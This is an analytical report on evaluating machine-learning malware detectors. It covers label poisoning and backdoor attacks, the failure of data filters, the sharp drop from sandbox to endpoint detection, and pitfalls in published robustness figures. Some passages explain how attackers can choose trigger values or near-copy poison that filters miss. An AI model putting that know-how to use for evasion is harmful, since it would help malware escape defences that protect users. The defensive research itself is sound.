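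Three of the six defences made the attack more successful against MalConv2, one of the two raw-byte detectors. The success rate rose from 86.7% to 88.3% with loss-based filtering, 91.7% with the spectral signature and 95.0% with the partition ensemble.

The data set was almost evenly balanced, so the poison made up about 3.7% of each class. A filter that ranked every poisoned file among the most suspicious 5% would have removed all of it. Yang and colleagues explain that the filters failed because such filters rely on poison looking abnormal, while the altered files stay close to normal ones in the features that the detectors use.

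The partition ensemble was unlikely to withstand this attack, which used a hundred poisoned samples per target. Five members can withstand only two, even when they all agree. Each member received about 20 of the poisoned samples and a fifth of the clean data, so its proportion of poison was the same as in the full training set. The result is a good argument against very small partition ensembles, but it doesn't show how one with hundreds of members would perform.

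When Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time without a defence and between 88.5% and 93.1% with one. Yang and colleagues recommend other measures they did not test. Defenders could record where each file came from, limit the number or training weight of near-copies, and recheck files, for example by running them in a sandbox, when their labels change abruptly or the engines disagree on them.

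### Filters that depend on the attacker's choices

Limiting near-copies is promising because near-copies that share a wrong label can get past a filter. Lan and colleagues tested Deep KNN, which compares a training sample's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours, against 100 altered copies of TikTok, using 3 and 11 neighbours. Each copy's nearest neighbours are mostly other copies with the same wrong label, so its label looks normal.

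The filter did not affect the attack on the support vector machine, and it made the attack on the neural network more successful. For boosted trees, it helped at an FPR of 0.1% but not at 1%. Against randomly chosen wrong labels, the filter with 11 neighbours raised the neural network's TPR by 20% and lowered the boosted trees' TPR by 20%, both at an FPR of 0.1%. It also reduced detection by random forests when the training data had not been poisoned.

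When backdoored samples have correct labels, filters can look for a repeated pattern instead. Utomo and colleagues tested Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags samples that are quickly separated from the rest. They poisoned 1% of the training data, using benign files that resemble malware, and varied only the values in the pattern. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of poisoned files the filter found.

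| Values in the pattern | EMBER 2018: success | EMBER 2018: poison found | EMBER 2024: success | EMBER 2024: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| High but not extreme values | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values from typical benign files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

An attacker who gives up a few points of success can hide most of the poison from the filter, so an evaluator who tested only rare values would wrongly conclude that the filter solves the problem. Two other filters showed the same tendency, although one, which looks for dense clusters, still found 27% to 44% of the less conspicuous poison.

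A filter's performance also depends on which features it examines. In the earlier EMBER backdoor experiments, Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files for two kinds of pattern when it used only the 32 most influential features, but it also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 harmless files. With the full set of features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

Some defenders receive a finished model and have no training data to filter. *PBP* (2024) describes a method for removing a backdoor after training and reports that it cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%. The tests covered two known attacks on static Windows and Android data.

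Results like this need testing against a wider range of attacks before a vendor can rely on them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tested only attacks with wrong labels, and almost none tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10. Nearly 60% of the defences repair or inspect a finished model. Methods that clean the data before training are rare, although vendors could use them most easily because they control their own training data. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up, but these experiments used images.

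### Applying the results to traces

All the malware results above come from static features. The algebra of weight decay and the counting argument for partitions don't depend on the type of data, but the partition guarantee holds for traces only if each submitted program affects only one ensemble member. Three details of a behavioural system could break that condition.

- A vendor may run the same program several times and keep every trace. If the hash depends on the trace, one program can reach several members. Hashing the original file avoids this.
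- Many systems choose their features from the whole data set, as Stokes and colleagues did when they kept the 50,000 most informative ones. A poisoned sample could then influence every member through that choice. Levine and Feizi avoided a similar leak by calculating the constants that scale the images separately for each partition.
- An embedding of API calls that all members share would have the same problem, unless the vendor trained it on trusted traces.

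The filters also fail on dynamic traces if the altered copies still run and their traces stay close to the target's. Variation between runs might scatter the copies and make a nearest-neighbour filter more likely to flag their labels, but it would scatter honest samples as well. For backdoors, the filter's success would depend on how often the attacker's call sequence occurs in ordinary software. A defender can measure that frequency on trusted traces before choosing a filter, and should test both common and rare sequences.

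## Why sandbox benchmarks overstate detection on users' machines

Researchers usually train a behavioural classifier on traces from one sandbox and test it on more traces from the same sandbox, but a detector on an endpoint has to judge traces from users' own computers. Kaya and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, their sandbox-trained models caught about 95% of the malware in sandbox traces but only about 17% in endpoint traces, although nobody had tuned that malware to fool the models.

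### Where the traces came from

The endpoint traces come from an antivirus vendor whose product recorded programs on customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues had already used these recordings in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021) to study how much malware behaviour varies. Kaya and colleagues reprocessed and relabelled them, leaving about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The product recorded only programs that its earlier stages could not classify, so all the malware in the data had passed the vendor's static defences and infected a real machine.

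The team downloaded its sandbox traces as reports from two commercial sandboxes, Tencent HABO and VirusTotal's own, covering about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs. It did not run the programs itself because old malware often stops working once its authors' servers shut down. It used only reports made within six months of a program's first appearance.

The sandboxes record more than the antivirus product does, so the team reduced every trace to the events that all three sources share. These events are creating files, processes and mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate), creating and deleting registry keys, and injecting code into other processes. Programs that first appeared before 1 April 2018 went into the training data and later ones into the test data. A program counted as malware if more than five VirusTotal engines flagged it. The endpoint test set has about 400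 malicious and 8,100 benign programs.

The team trained three types of neural network. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, such as a folder and the file inside it. The second, based on the earlier detector Neurlux, processes the trace as text and combines convolution (which detects short local patterns) with attention (which weighs distant parts of the trace against each other). The third is a transformer based on the detector Nebula.

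Some malware had more than 400 endpoint traces. To count each program once, the team randomly picked one trace per program from the first day anyone ran it, calculated the TPR, and averaged the result over 100 such draws.

### How far detection fell

The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Each row gives the average for the 20 models that did best on that row's test set.

| Training traces | Test traces | Pair-counting model | Convolution and attention | Transformer |
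|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

The models lost at least a quarter of their detections when moved to another sandbox, and most of the rest when moved to endpoints. Training on data from both sandboxes hardly helped, with a true positive rate (TPR) of at most 17.5% on endpoints. The simplest model did best there. The changes described below raised endpoint TPR from 17% to 22% for sandbox-trained models and from 49% to 52% for endpoint-trained ones.

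Even 17% is optimistic, because the team chose the models using the endpoint test set. A developer without endpoint traces would have to use sandbox results instead. When the team chose pair-counting models by their results on the sandbox they were trained on, the Tencent-trained model had an endpoint TPR of 11.2% and the VirusTotal-trained model had 7.5%. Choosing by results on the other sandbox raised these to 13.9% and 14.2%, so a second sandbox is more useful for choosing a model than for training it.

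The low TPR also makes alarms less reliable. In the endpoint test set, an FPR of 1% means about 81 false alarms. A model with a TPR of 17% catches about 68 malicious programs, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. At the same FPR, a model with a TPR of 49.5% catches about 198, so about 29% of its alarms are wrong.

These figures are detection rates for the behavioural model alone, not for a whole antivirus product. If the earlier stages catch 95% of all malware and the behavioural model catches 17% of the remainder, the product catches 95.9%. If the model matched its sandbox detection rate of 95%, the product would catch 99.8%. With the lower rate, the product misses about 17 times as much malware.

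Detection also drops in the other direction. On the public leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues maintain, models trained on endpoint traces catch only 9% to 21% of the malware in sandbox traces. So endpoint traces can't just be harder to classify, because a model trained on them would then do well on sandbox traces. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the training data differ from the data the model is used on. Here, both the programs and their recorded behaviour differ.

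### Earlier filters leave the harder programs

Test sets drawn from public malware collections still contain the easily detected programs that blocklists, signatures and static models would have removed, so they overstate how well a detector performs when it runs after those filters.

To measure this effect, Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test set so that each malware family had the same share as on endpoints. The traces still came from the sandbox. The table shows the TPR of pair-counting models chosen for their endpoint results, so the first sandbox figure is 93.2% rather than 95.0%.

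| Test samples | Sandbox to sandbox | Sandbox to endpoint | Endpoint to endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 93.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Malware families in endpoint proportions | 63.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Disputed samples discarded | 96.7% | 22.6% | 66.9% |

Resampling alone lowered the sandbox TPR by 30 points. Much of that drop comes from generic malware, which antivirus engines flag without assigning it to a family. It makes up 23.8% of the malware on endpoints but only 4.8% in the sandbox data, and the sandbox-trained model detected only 38.4% of it even in the sandbox. The known families were also harder to detect, and resampling lowered the sandbox TPR from 95.6% to 72.1% even with generic malware left out.

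Harder malware therefore accounts for most of the gap between 93.2% and the endpoint-trained model's 49.5%. It accounts for less than half of the sandbox-trained model's fall to 16.7%, since 46.5 of the 76.5 points remain after resampling. The experiment may understate the effect of the filters because it matched only the malware families, leaving the benign programs unchanged, and could not select the more evasive members of each family.

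Benign programs that reach the last stage can also be unusually difficult to classify. Microsoft was the largest known publisher of benign software in the endpoint test set, with 7.8% of the programs. Nearly all of these were Windows Defender updates, while the sandbox test set contained only two such updates. The updates make sensitive changes to the system, much as malware does. The endpoint-trained model gave them an average score of 37%, about two and a half times the benign average. When these updates were the only benign programs in the test, its AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%.

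The last row of the table shows the effect of discarding programs on which the antivirus engines disagree, as many researchers do. Kaya and colleagues call a program borderline if at least one engine but fewer than 20 flag it. Borderline programs make up 27.7% of the endpoint test set and 15.9% of the sandbox one. Excluding them raised the same endpoint-trained model's TPR by 17.4 points. A vendor can't exclude them, because a customer who opens a borderline program still needs a verdict.

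### The same program on different computers

Avllazagaj and colleagues measured how much a program's behaviour varies between computers, using 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers. They included only programs that had run on at least ten computers, and compared traces recorded within a week of each other so that most of the variation would come from differences between computers rather than dates.

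The number of actions a program takes varies more between runs for malware than for benign programs. The median interquartile range across a program's traces was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs, while the average trace had 150 actions. The Ramnit worm shows one cause of this variation. It creates many mutexes when it runs with ordinary user rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, but not elsewhere. A signature based on those mutexes would work well in a Windows 7 sandbox but miss many infections on users' machines.

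When a program ran affected its behavior less than which machine it ran on. A week after the first run, a typical malicious program left out about six of its earlier actions and added about one. Some actions may have been missing only because the malware did not need to create the same files again.

Kaya and colleagues compared whole traces using the normalised compression distance, which is near 0 if one trace makes the other easy to compress and near 1 if the two have nothing in common.

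| Programs | Within the Tencent sandbox | Between the two sandboxes | Between endpoints | Tencent sandbox to endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (ransomware) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet (banking trojan) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Khalesi (information stealer) | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Opera (browser) | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Roblox (game platform) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

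The Tencent sandbox traces of Opera are nearly identical, but two endpoint traces of Opera differ almost as much as a sandbox trace and an endpoint trace do. The sandbox-trained model had lower confidence on endpoint traces that were further from the sandbox traces of their family. For Emotet, its average score fell from 90% at a distance of 0.60 to 60% at 0.75.

Benign programs vary partly because people use them differently. The Roblox launcher either downloads game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. One sandbox recorded the download, and the other recorded only a log file, probably because the program could not reach the internet. Neither started a game, so a model trained on these reports would have no example of the launcher's main purpose.

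Models trained on endpoint traces have a milder form of the problem. Their scores for the same program varied between traces, with an average standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points for malicious programs and 5.6 for benign ones. Training on more endpoint traces per program raised the TPR from 43.0% with one trace to 44.8% with two and 49.5% with four, but sixteen traces raised it only to 49.9%.

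Avllazagaj and colleagues reached a similar number with a different method. They looked for pieces of text, such as parts of file names, that occur in a program's malicious traces and never in benign ones. File names from a single computer matched 82% of the same program's other runs on average. Coverage stopped improving after three computers for file names, four for command lines and seven for folder paths. They suggest running each sample on three to seven differently configured virtual machines, and again about three weeks later. However, their counts come from real computers, and virtual machines built by one vendor may well vary less. Kaya and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding a second sandbox, which they attribute to the sandboxes being too alike. In the distances above, the sandboxes were more alike than the endpoints for WannaCry and the two benign programs, but slightly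 less alike for Emotet and Khalesi.

### What a model learns from a sandbox

A model trained on very similar traces can pick up features of the sandbox itself. One of the two sandboxes had a Chinese web browser installed, presumably to make it look like a typical computer in China, and malware that infects other programs attached itself to the browser. In that sandbox's training data, 9.0% of samples interacted with the browser, and all of them were malicious. None of the other sandbox's samples interacted with it, and the 0.2% of endpoint samples that did were all benign.

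In the training data, the browser is a strong sign of malware, so a model that relies on it may learn less about what else the malware does. On a user's computer, the same malware would infect whatever programs it found there. Kaya and colleagues identified more than 100 such artefacts and found that recording more detail made the problem worse. Models trained on the Tencent sandbox's fuller reports had a TPR of 97.8% on that sandbox and 53.4% on the other. Models trained on reduced traces, from which the team had removed events that endpoints don't record, had TPRs of 95.0% and 60.7%.

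Malware that detects a sandbox and quits also misleads the models, because it leaves a very short trace. In the sandbox data, very short traces came mostly from malware, and the models learned to give them high scores. On endpoints, short traces are no more likely to be malicious than longer ones. About a fifth of endpoint traces have fewer than ten actions, and on these the sandbox-trained model's true positive rate was 15%, compared with 20% overall.

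To test whether evasion was responsible, the team split 30 malware families by whether their sandbox traces were shorter than their endpoint traces. The nine families with shorter sandbox traces probably include more evasive malware.

| Families | Sandbox to sandbox | Sandbox to endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9 probably evasive | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| 21 probably not evasive | 83.0% | 23.3% |

The evasive families were easier to detect in the sandbox, as one would expect if the model treats an early exit as a sign of malware. A benchmark can therefore credit a classifier with detecting malware that did nothing malicious during the sandbox run. The endpoint column is weaker evidence because the evasive group has only 49 endpoint samples, so a difference of three points amounts to one or two programs.

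A more realistic sandbox might produce better training data, but Kaya and colleagues could not test this because they had no control over how their two sandboxes were configured. Building a sandbox that passes for a user's computer remains difficult. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues tested seven commercial and open-source sandboxes in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) and could distinguish all of them from the reference machines.

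### Wrong labels without an attacker

Borderline programs also harm training because their labels are more often wrong. The endpoint training data contained 19 programs from Roblox, a legitimate company. The team's rule labelled six of them as malware because more than five antivirus engines had flagged each one. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test data were labelled as malware, but the endpoint-trained model gave their traces an average score of 40%. The effect of this accidental mislabelling resembled that of a deliberate attack on antivirus labels.

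Kaya and colleagues responded with soft labels, which express how many engines agree. If *d* engines flag a program, its label is

*y* = min((*d*/β)<sup>θ</sup>, 1)

where β is the number of engines that makes the label fully malicious and θ sets how quickly the label rises. The team used β = 20 and θ = 0.75 without careful tuning.

| Engines that flag the program | Ordinary label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
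| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 1 |

A sixth detection changes a program's ordinary label from benign to malware but raises its soft label only from 0.35 to 0.41, so a mistaken sixth detection does little harm with soft labels. Soft labels raised the convolution-and-attention model's TPR from 43.5% to 49.2% and the pair-counting model's from 49.5% to 50.6%. The first model, which is more complex, probably gained more because it had fitted the wrong labels more closely.

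The team considers the overall effect of label noise minimal because the training labels agree with more recent ones for 97% of the endpoint samples. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 3% of 17,000 programs is about 510, roughly as many as the malicious programs in the whole training set. The team could also find labels from before April 2018 for only about 24% of the endpoint samples.

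Malware may do nothing malicious in a given run, for example because it fails to start or its server is offline, and the trace from that run is then mislabeled as malicious. To see how common this is, Kaya and colleagues looked for known signs of infection in traces of WannaCry, which analysts have documented thoroughly. They found at least one sign in 97.7% of the endpoint traces and 89.9% of the Tencent traces.

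The endpoint-trained model gave WannaCry traces an average score of 97% when they contained a known sign and 52% when they did not, compared with about 13% for benign traces. Kaya and colleagues see the 52% as a strength, since malware that reaches a user's computer is dangerous even if one run fails. It is unclear whether 52% would be high enough to raise an alarm at an FPR of 1%. WannaCry may also be an unusually favourable case, and families that depend on a remote server could leave many more traces without a known sign.

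### Why rejecting unfamiliar traces helps little

A detector could decline to judge traces that look unlike its training data. Kaya and colleagues tried this with ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations inside a network so that its output probabilities better indicate how unfamiliar an input is. They set the cut-off so that the detector rejected a chosen share of traces from its own sandbox, then applied the same cut-off to endpoint traces. The last column is the product of the share of malware accepted and the TPR among accepted traces.

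| Own-sandbox traces rejected | Endpoint malware rejected | Benign endpoint traces rejected | TPR among accepted traces | Share of all endpoint malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% | 8.3% |

The TPR rises because the detector declines to classify most of the malware. At the strictest setting, it catches half as much malware as it did without rejection. A person or another tool then has to judge two thirds of the malware and nearly half of the benign programs while they are already running on the user's computer.

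Rejection works better when malware changes gradually, because the detector can set aside the few unfamiliar programs for an analyst to label and learn from them later. In earlier research on gradual change, detectors rejected malware at much higher rates than benign programs. Here the detector also rejected many benign programs, because the whole environment was new to it from the first day.

### Training for endpoints

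Changing the mix of training samples worked better than rejecting traces, but it required some knowledge of endpoints. Giving every malware family equal weight in the sandbox training set, a common remedy when a model performs poorly on small groups, lowered endpoint TPR from 16.7% to 15.9%. With more than 600 families, some wrongly tagged, equal weight gives a handful of doubtful samples as much influence as a major threat. Matching the sandbox set's family proportions to those in the endpoint training data raised TPR to 20.0%. Vendors without endpoint traces might estimate these proportions from threat reports, though less precisely.

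Invariant learning is meant to stop a model from relying on features of one environment. The network first turns a trace *x* into an embedding, enc(*x*), and then scores the embedding. The team took pairs of traces, *x* and *x*′, that the same program had left in different environments, and added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>classification</sub> − α · average of cos(enc(*x*), enc(*x*′))

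The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and α sets the strength of the term. Suppose a program's two sandbox traces differ mainly in whether it infected the preinstalled browser, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so with α = 0.32 the term contributes −0.19 to the loss. It would contribute −0.32 if the embeddings pointed in the same direction. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the embeddings depend less on whether the program infected the browser. If α is too large, the network may give all programs the same embedding, and the classifier could not use it to distinguish malware from benign programs.

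Using about 15,000 pairs from the two sandboxes raised the sandbox-trained model's endpoint TPR from 20.0% to 21.6%. Pairs from different computers raised the TPR of the endpoint-trained model with soft labels from 50.6% to 51.8%. The method also made verdicts steadier for benign programs. The average standard deviation of an endpoint-trained model's scores across traces of one benign program fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the deviation for malware did not change. Some features of an environment help detection, for example when a malware family evades one sandbox but not the other, so forcing the model to ignore them all discards useful information.

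A vendor with only a few endpoint traces can also start from a sandbox-trained model and retrain its last layer on those traces. This gave a TPR three to five points higher than training from scratch when less than 30% of the endpoint data was used, but training from scratch was best with more data.

### Testing in order of time

Splitting the data by date removes another source of inflated results. Suppose a malware family appears in March and a variant follows in June. A random split can put the June variant in the training set and the March original in the test set, so the model trains on malware that didn't exist when the original appeared. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that such splits, together with unrealistic proportions of malware in training and test data, commonly inflate results. The study tested three Android classifiers on 129,000 apps from three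 years. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even regular retraining may not keep a classifier's performance consistent.

Behavioural benchmarks have started to include newer malware in their test data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Dynamic Malware Behavior Dataset (DMBD)* (2025) covers 65,416 programs, each run for five minutes. Baseline models reached 95.4% accuracy on the test set, but the laboratory reports, without giving the size of the drop, that performance deteriorates on malware from 2024, which is not in the training data.

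In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on sandbox reports of programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on programs from the next twelve months. Neurlux caught 92.5% of the malware on average, at a false positive rate of 0.97%. The similar model in Kaya and colleagues' study, also trained on sandbox traces, caught 10% to 11% on endpoints. The programs and the content of the traces differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a year of change in malware evidently reduces detection far less than the move from sandboxes to endpoints.

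Trident uses a language model to write detection rules from the sandbox reports of known malware, and discards any rule that flags a benign training program. It then takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model's verdict and a static classifier. Its F1 score stayed at about 0.975 over the year, while the static classifier's fell to 0.91. Rules that describe malicious actions might also carry over to endpoints better than statistical clues do, but Saul and colleagues tested them only on sandbox reports. The check against benign programs would not remove a rule based on the Chinese browser, because no benign program in that sandbox touched it.

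### How far the endpoint figures can be trusted

The endpoint data come from one vendor's customers in 2018, cover only Windows, and contain no network activity. The test set has about 400 malicious programs, so a TPR near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is small compared with the fall from 95% to 17%, but it matters for the smaller improvements. The team also chose its models on the test data because it had too little malware for a separate validation set, which inflates every endpoint figure. Using complete traces inflates the figures too, since a detector that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts anything would see less.

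A large vendor with more endpoint data might achieve better detection than these figures suggest, but Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap. In their test with two traces per program, the true-positive rate rose from 35% to 41% and then 46% as they trained on a quarter, half and all of their training programs. Even if every further doubling added five points, reaching 95% would take nearly ten doublings, or about 900 times as much data.

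No attacker in the study adapted malware to the detectors. Kaya and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to attackers who do, so the TPR of 52% is not an estimate of robustness.

The gap also matters less when a system can hold a file until it has been classified. A mail server can run an attachment in a sandbox before delivering it and classify the sandbox trace, which removes the change of environment. The mix of programs is still harder, so the 63.2% from the resampling test is a better guide to performance there than 95%.

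Few studies since 2025 appear to dispute the gap or repeat the measurement on a large scale. *Whetstones* (2026), which tests a behavioural detector against an adaptive AI agent, also reports that differences between machines, rather than a lack of model capacity, caused most of its false positives. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) evaluates signatures, a static model and a dynamic model as one chain. Kaya and colleagues had wanted to do this but lacked the original program files. Each stage can filter the training data for the next, which reduced the resources needed for training with only a marginal loss of detection. The dynamic model still classifies sandbox traces, so the experiment tests the filtering but not how detection changes on endpoints.

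Kaya and colleagues offer to run other researchers' detectors on their endpoint traces and publish the scores on a leaderboard. All six entries are the team's own, from March 2025, and the best has a true positive rate of 51.8%.

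## What a published robustness figure leaves out

An attack success rate applies to one set of test conditions, including the choice of files, the threshold and the limit on the attacker. Replacing sandbox traces with endpoint traces changes the results drastically, but less visible choices also affect them. Stokes and colleagues published enough detail about the Microsoft experiment for readers to work out how several of their choices affected the results.

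### Duplicates and random splits

With one hidden layer, the Microsoft network misclassified 0.43% of test files when the data included every file, and 1.14% when the team kept only one file per distinct feature vector. Only 53% of the 4.5 million files had distinct vectors, so easy duplicates could account for part of the difference. If the network had classified every duplicate correctly and still misclassified 1.14% of the other files, its overall error would have been 0.60%. The measured error was lower, so the network probably also did better on those other files, most likely because it had trained on copies of them.

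A random split often puts duplicates of test files in the training set. Stokes and colleagues used 64% of their distinct vectors for training. At that proportion, a test file with one duplicate has a 64% chance of having that duplicate in the training set, and a test file with five duplicates has a more than 99% chance of having at least one there.

The duplicates also affected which network looked best. With all files included, the error rose steadily with depth, from 0.43% for one hidden layer to 0.48% for four. With only distinct vectors included, the four-layer network came second and the two-layer network last.

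Memorizing a training sample helps a classifier recognize exact copies, but it doesn't help much against an attacker, whose altered program produces a new vector. A test set full of duplicates can therefore overstate ordinary detection without measuring robustness. It can also distort the attack success rate, because a hundred copies of one easily disguised program count as a hundred successes. Counting distinct vectors isn't always better, since users encounter files, and one piece of malware may reach thousands of users. Publishing both the per-file and per-vector figures avoids having to choose between them.

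Removing exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates, such as two variants that differ in one of the 50,000 features. Stokes and colleagues split their files at random and give no collection dates, so some variants in the training set may be newer than their relatives in the test set. This could make detection look easier and evasion look harder. Suppose each change lowers a program's logit gap by 1. If the gap is 5.5 for a variant of familiar malware and 1.5 for a new family, evasion takes six changes for the first program and two for the second. A random split fills the test set with familiar variants. It is unknown how much this affected the Microsoft results.

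The team removed duplicate vectors before splitting the files, so they must have chosen the 50,000 features before the split too. Unless they used other data to choose them, the labels of files that later became test files influenced the choice. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call this test snooping in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found some form of data snooping, at least in part, in 73% of them.

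### Thresholds and false alarms

The error rates above are based on classifying a file as malware when its score is at least 0.5. Stokes and colleagues note that this threshold gives a higher false positive rate than their target of 0.01%. At the target rate, a classifier would raise 100 false alarms per million benign programs, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common malware is. The Microsoft data contained 43.8% malware, or about 780,000 malicious files per million benign ones, but malware is far rarer on a real network. The table uses an assumed TPR of 95% throughout, and the figure of 1,000 malicious programs is invented.

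| Malicious programs per million benign | FPR | Malware caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780,000 | 1% | 741,000 | 10,000 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

The last row is optimistic because a stricter threshold also lowers the TPR.

The attack success rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose a piece of malware has a logit gap of 6.5, which gives a score of 0.998, and each change again lowers the gap by 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs seven changes. If the vendor has to raise the threshold to 0.99 to reduce false alarms, the attacker needs only two. Stokes and colleagues don't specify the threshold they used to count successful attacks. If it was 0.5, the same attacks would succeed more often at the threshold that gives their target FPR.

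A very low FPR is also hard to measure. The Microsoft test set had about 326,000 benign files, so an FPR of 0.01% is about 33 false alarms, and chance could move that count by about 11 either way. The endpoint test set that Kaya and colleagues used had 8,100 benign programs, and 0.01% of those is less than one program. A detector with no false alarms on *n* benign programs could still have a true FPR of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so supporting a claim of 0.01% takes at least 30,000 benign programs.

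Accuracy can hide a large drop in detection when most test samples are benign. Arp and colleagues trained the DREBIN detector on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. It caught 96.4% of the malware when the malicious apps came from Chinese app markets, but 84.6% when they came from Google Play, as the benign apps did. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, so in the first test the model had partly learned to recognise the store.

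### Success at one budget

The Microsoft attacker stops after 20 changes. A success rate of 10% at that point means that 90% of the samples withstood 20 changes, but they could all fail at the 21st. Let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the smallest number of changes with which the attack fools the classifier on sample *i*. The success rate at a budget of *k* changes is

*S*(*k*) = share of samples with *m*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *k*

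so *S*(20) contains no information about samples that need more than 20. In this made-up example, the ranking of two defences depends on where the test stops.

| Changes allowed | Defence A: attack success | Defence B: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% |
| 50 | 70% | 20% |
| 100 | 95% | 25% |

A defender who saw only the second row would choose A, but a curve over many budgets would show that B is much better against a patient attacker.

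Stokes and colleagues plot attack success after each change for the undefended and distilled networks. For the ensembles, they give only the totals after 20 changes, so readers cannot tell whether success was levelling off or still rising.

Digregorio and colleagues tested Tarallo on call sequences, limiting the added calls to a share of the original trace. Their tests show how much this budget can matter in practice.

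| Limit on added calls | Tarallo | 2017 method of Rosenberg and colleagues | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.4% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 85.6% | 36.7% |
| 70% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% |

Random additions look like a minor threat at the lowest limit, but at the highest they fool the detector in most cases. The gap between the 2017 method and Tarallo also nearly disappears at the highest limit.

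*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending the curve of attack success against allowed changes until the attack succeeds every time. This also tests the attack itself. An attacker who may change every feature can copy the vector of a benign program, so if success levels off at 60%, the attack must have missed changes that work. If a malware attacker can only add calls, however, the plateau may be a real limit.

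An average success rate for each attack can also understate the risk. Stokes and colleagues report their six strategies separately, but a real attacker could try all six on each program. If two strategies each fool the classifier on 10% of the samples, together they could fool it on 10% to 20%, depending on how much the two sets of samples overlap. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and the checklist of Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each sample by the best attack against it.

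### Assumptions about malware and attackers

Stokes and colleagues state several assumptions openly. Some make the test too easy on the defence and others make it too hard.

| Assumption | What may happen in practice | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Malware doesn't notice the emulator | It recognises the emulator and stops before doing anything malicious | Too easy |
| Malware doesn't react to the missing network | It waits for a server and shows little behaviour | Too easy |
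| The attacker stops after 20 changes | The attacker continues | Too easy |
| The attacker can remove any indicator | The malware can't work without some of them | Too hard |
| The attacker knows every parameter and threshold, including those of each ensemble member | The attacker knows much less, especially about a model on the vendor's servers | Too hard for most attackers |

These errors don't predictably cancel out. Malware that recognises the emulator may need none of the 20 changes, while malware that depends on its most suspicious call may be unable to evade detection. Rerunning the altered programs would resolve some of this uncertainty. In most of the Tarallo tests, attacks succeeded less often when the altered programs had to run.

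Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is still sensible for a worst-case test. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A new random mask drawn for each scan could qualify, but the weights of a classifier on a user's computer would not.

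### Detection and robustness combined

An attack success rate usually leaves out malware that the classifier misses without any attack. If *A* is the success rate among detected samples, the share of all malware that the classifier still catches under attack is

TPR × (1 − *A*)

The table applies this to rounded detection rates from Kaya and colleagues, all at an FPR of 1%. It is only an illustration, because they tested no attacks. The values of *A* are assumptions that roughly match the upper limits for Microsoft's undefended one-layer network (30%) and five-member ensemble (10%).

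| Training and test traces | No attack | *A* = 10% | *A* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, sandbox | 95% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| Sandbox, endpoint | 17% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
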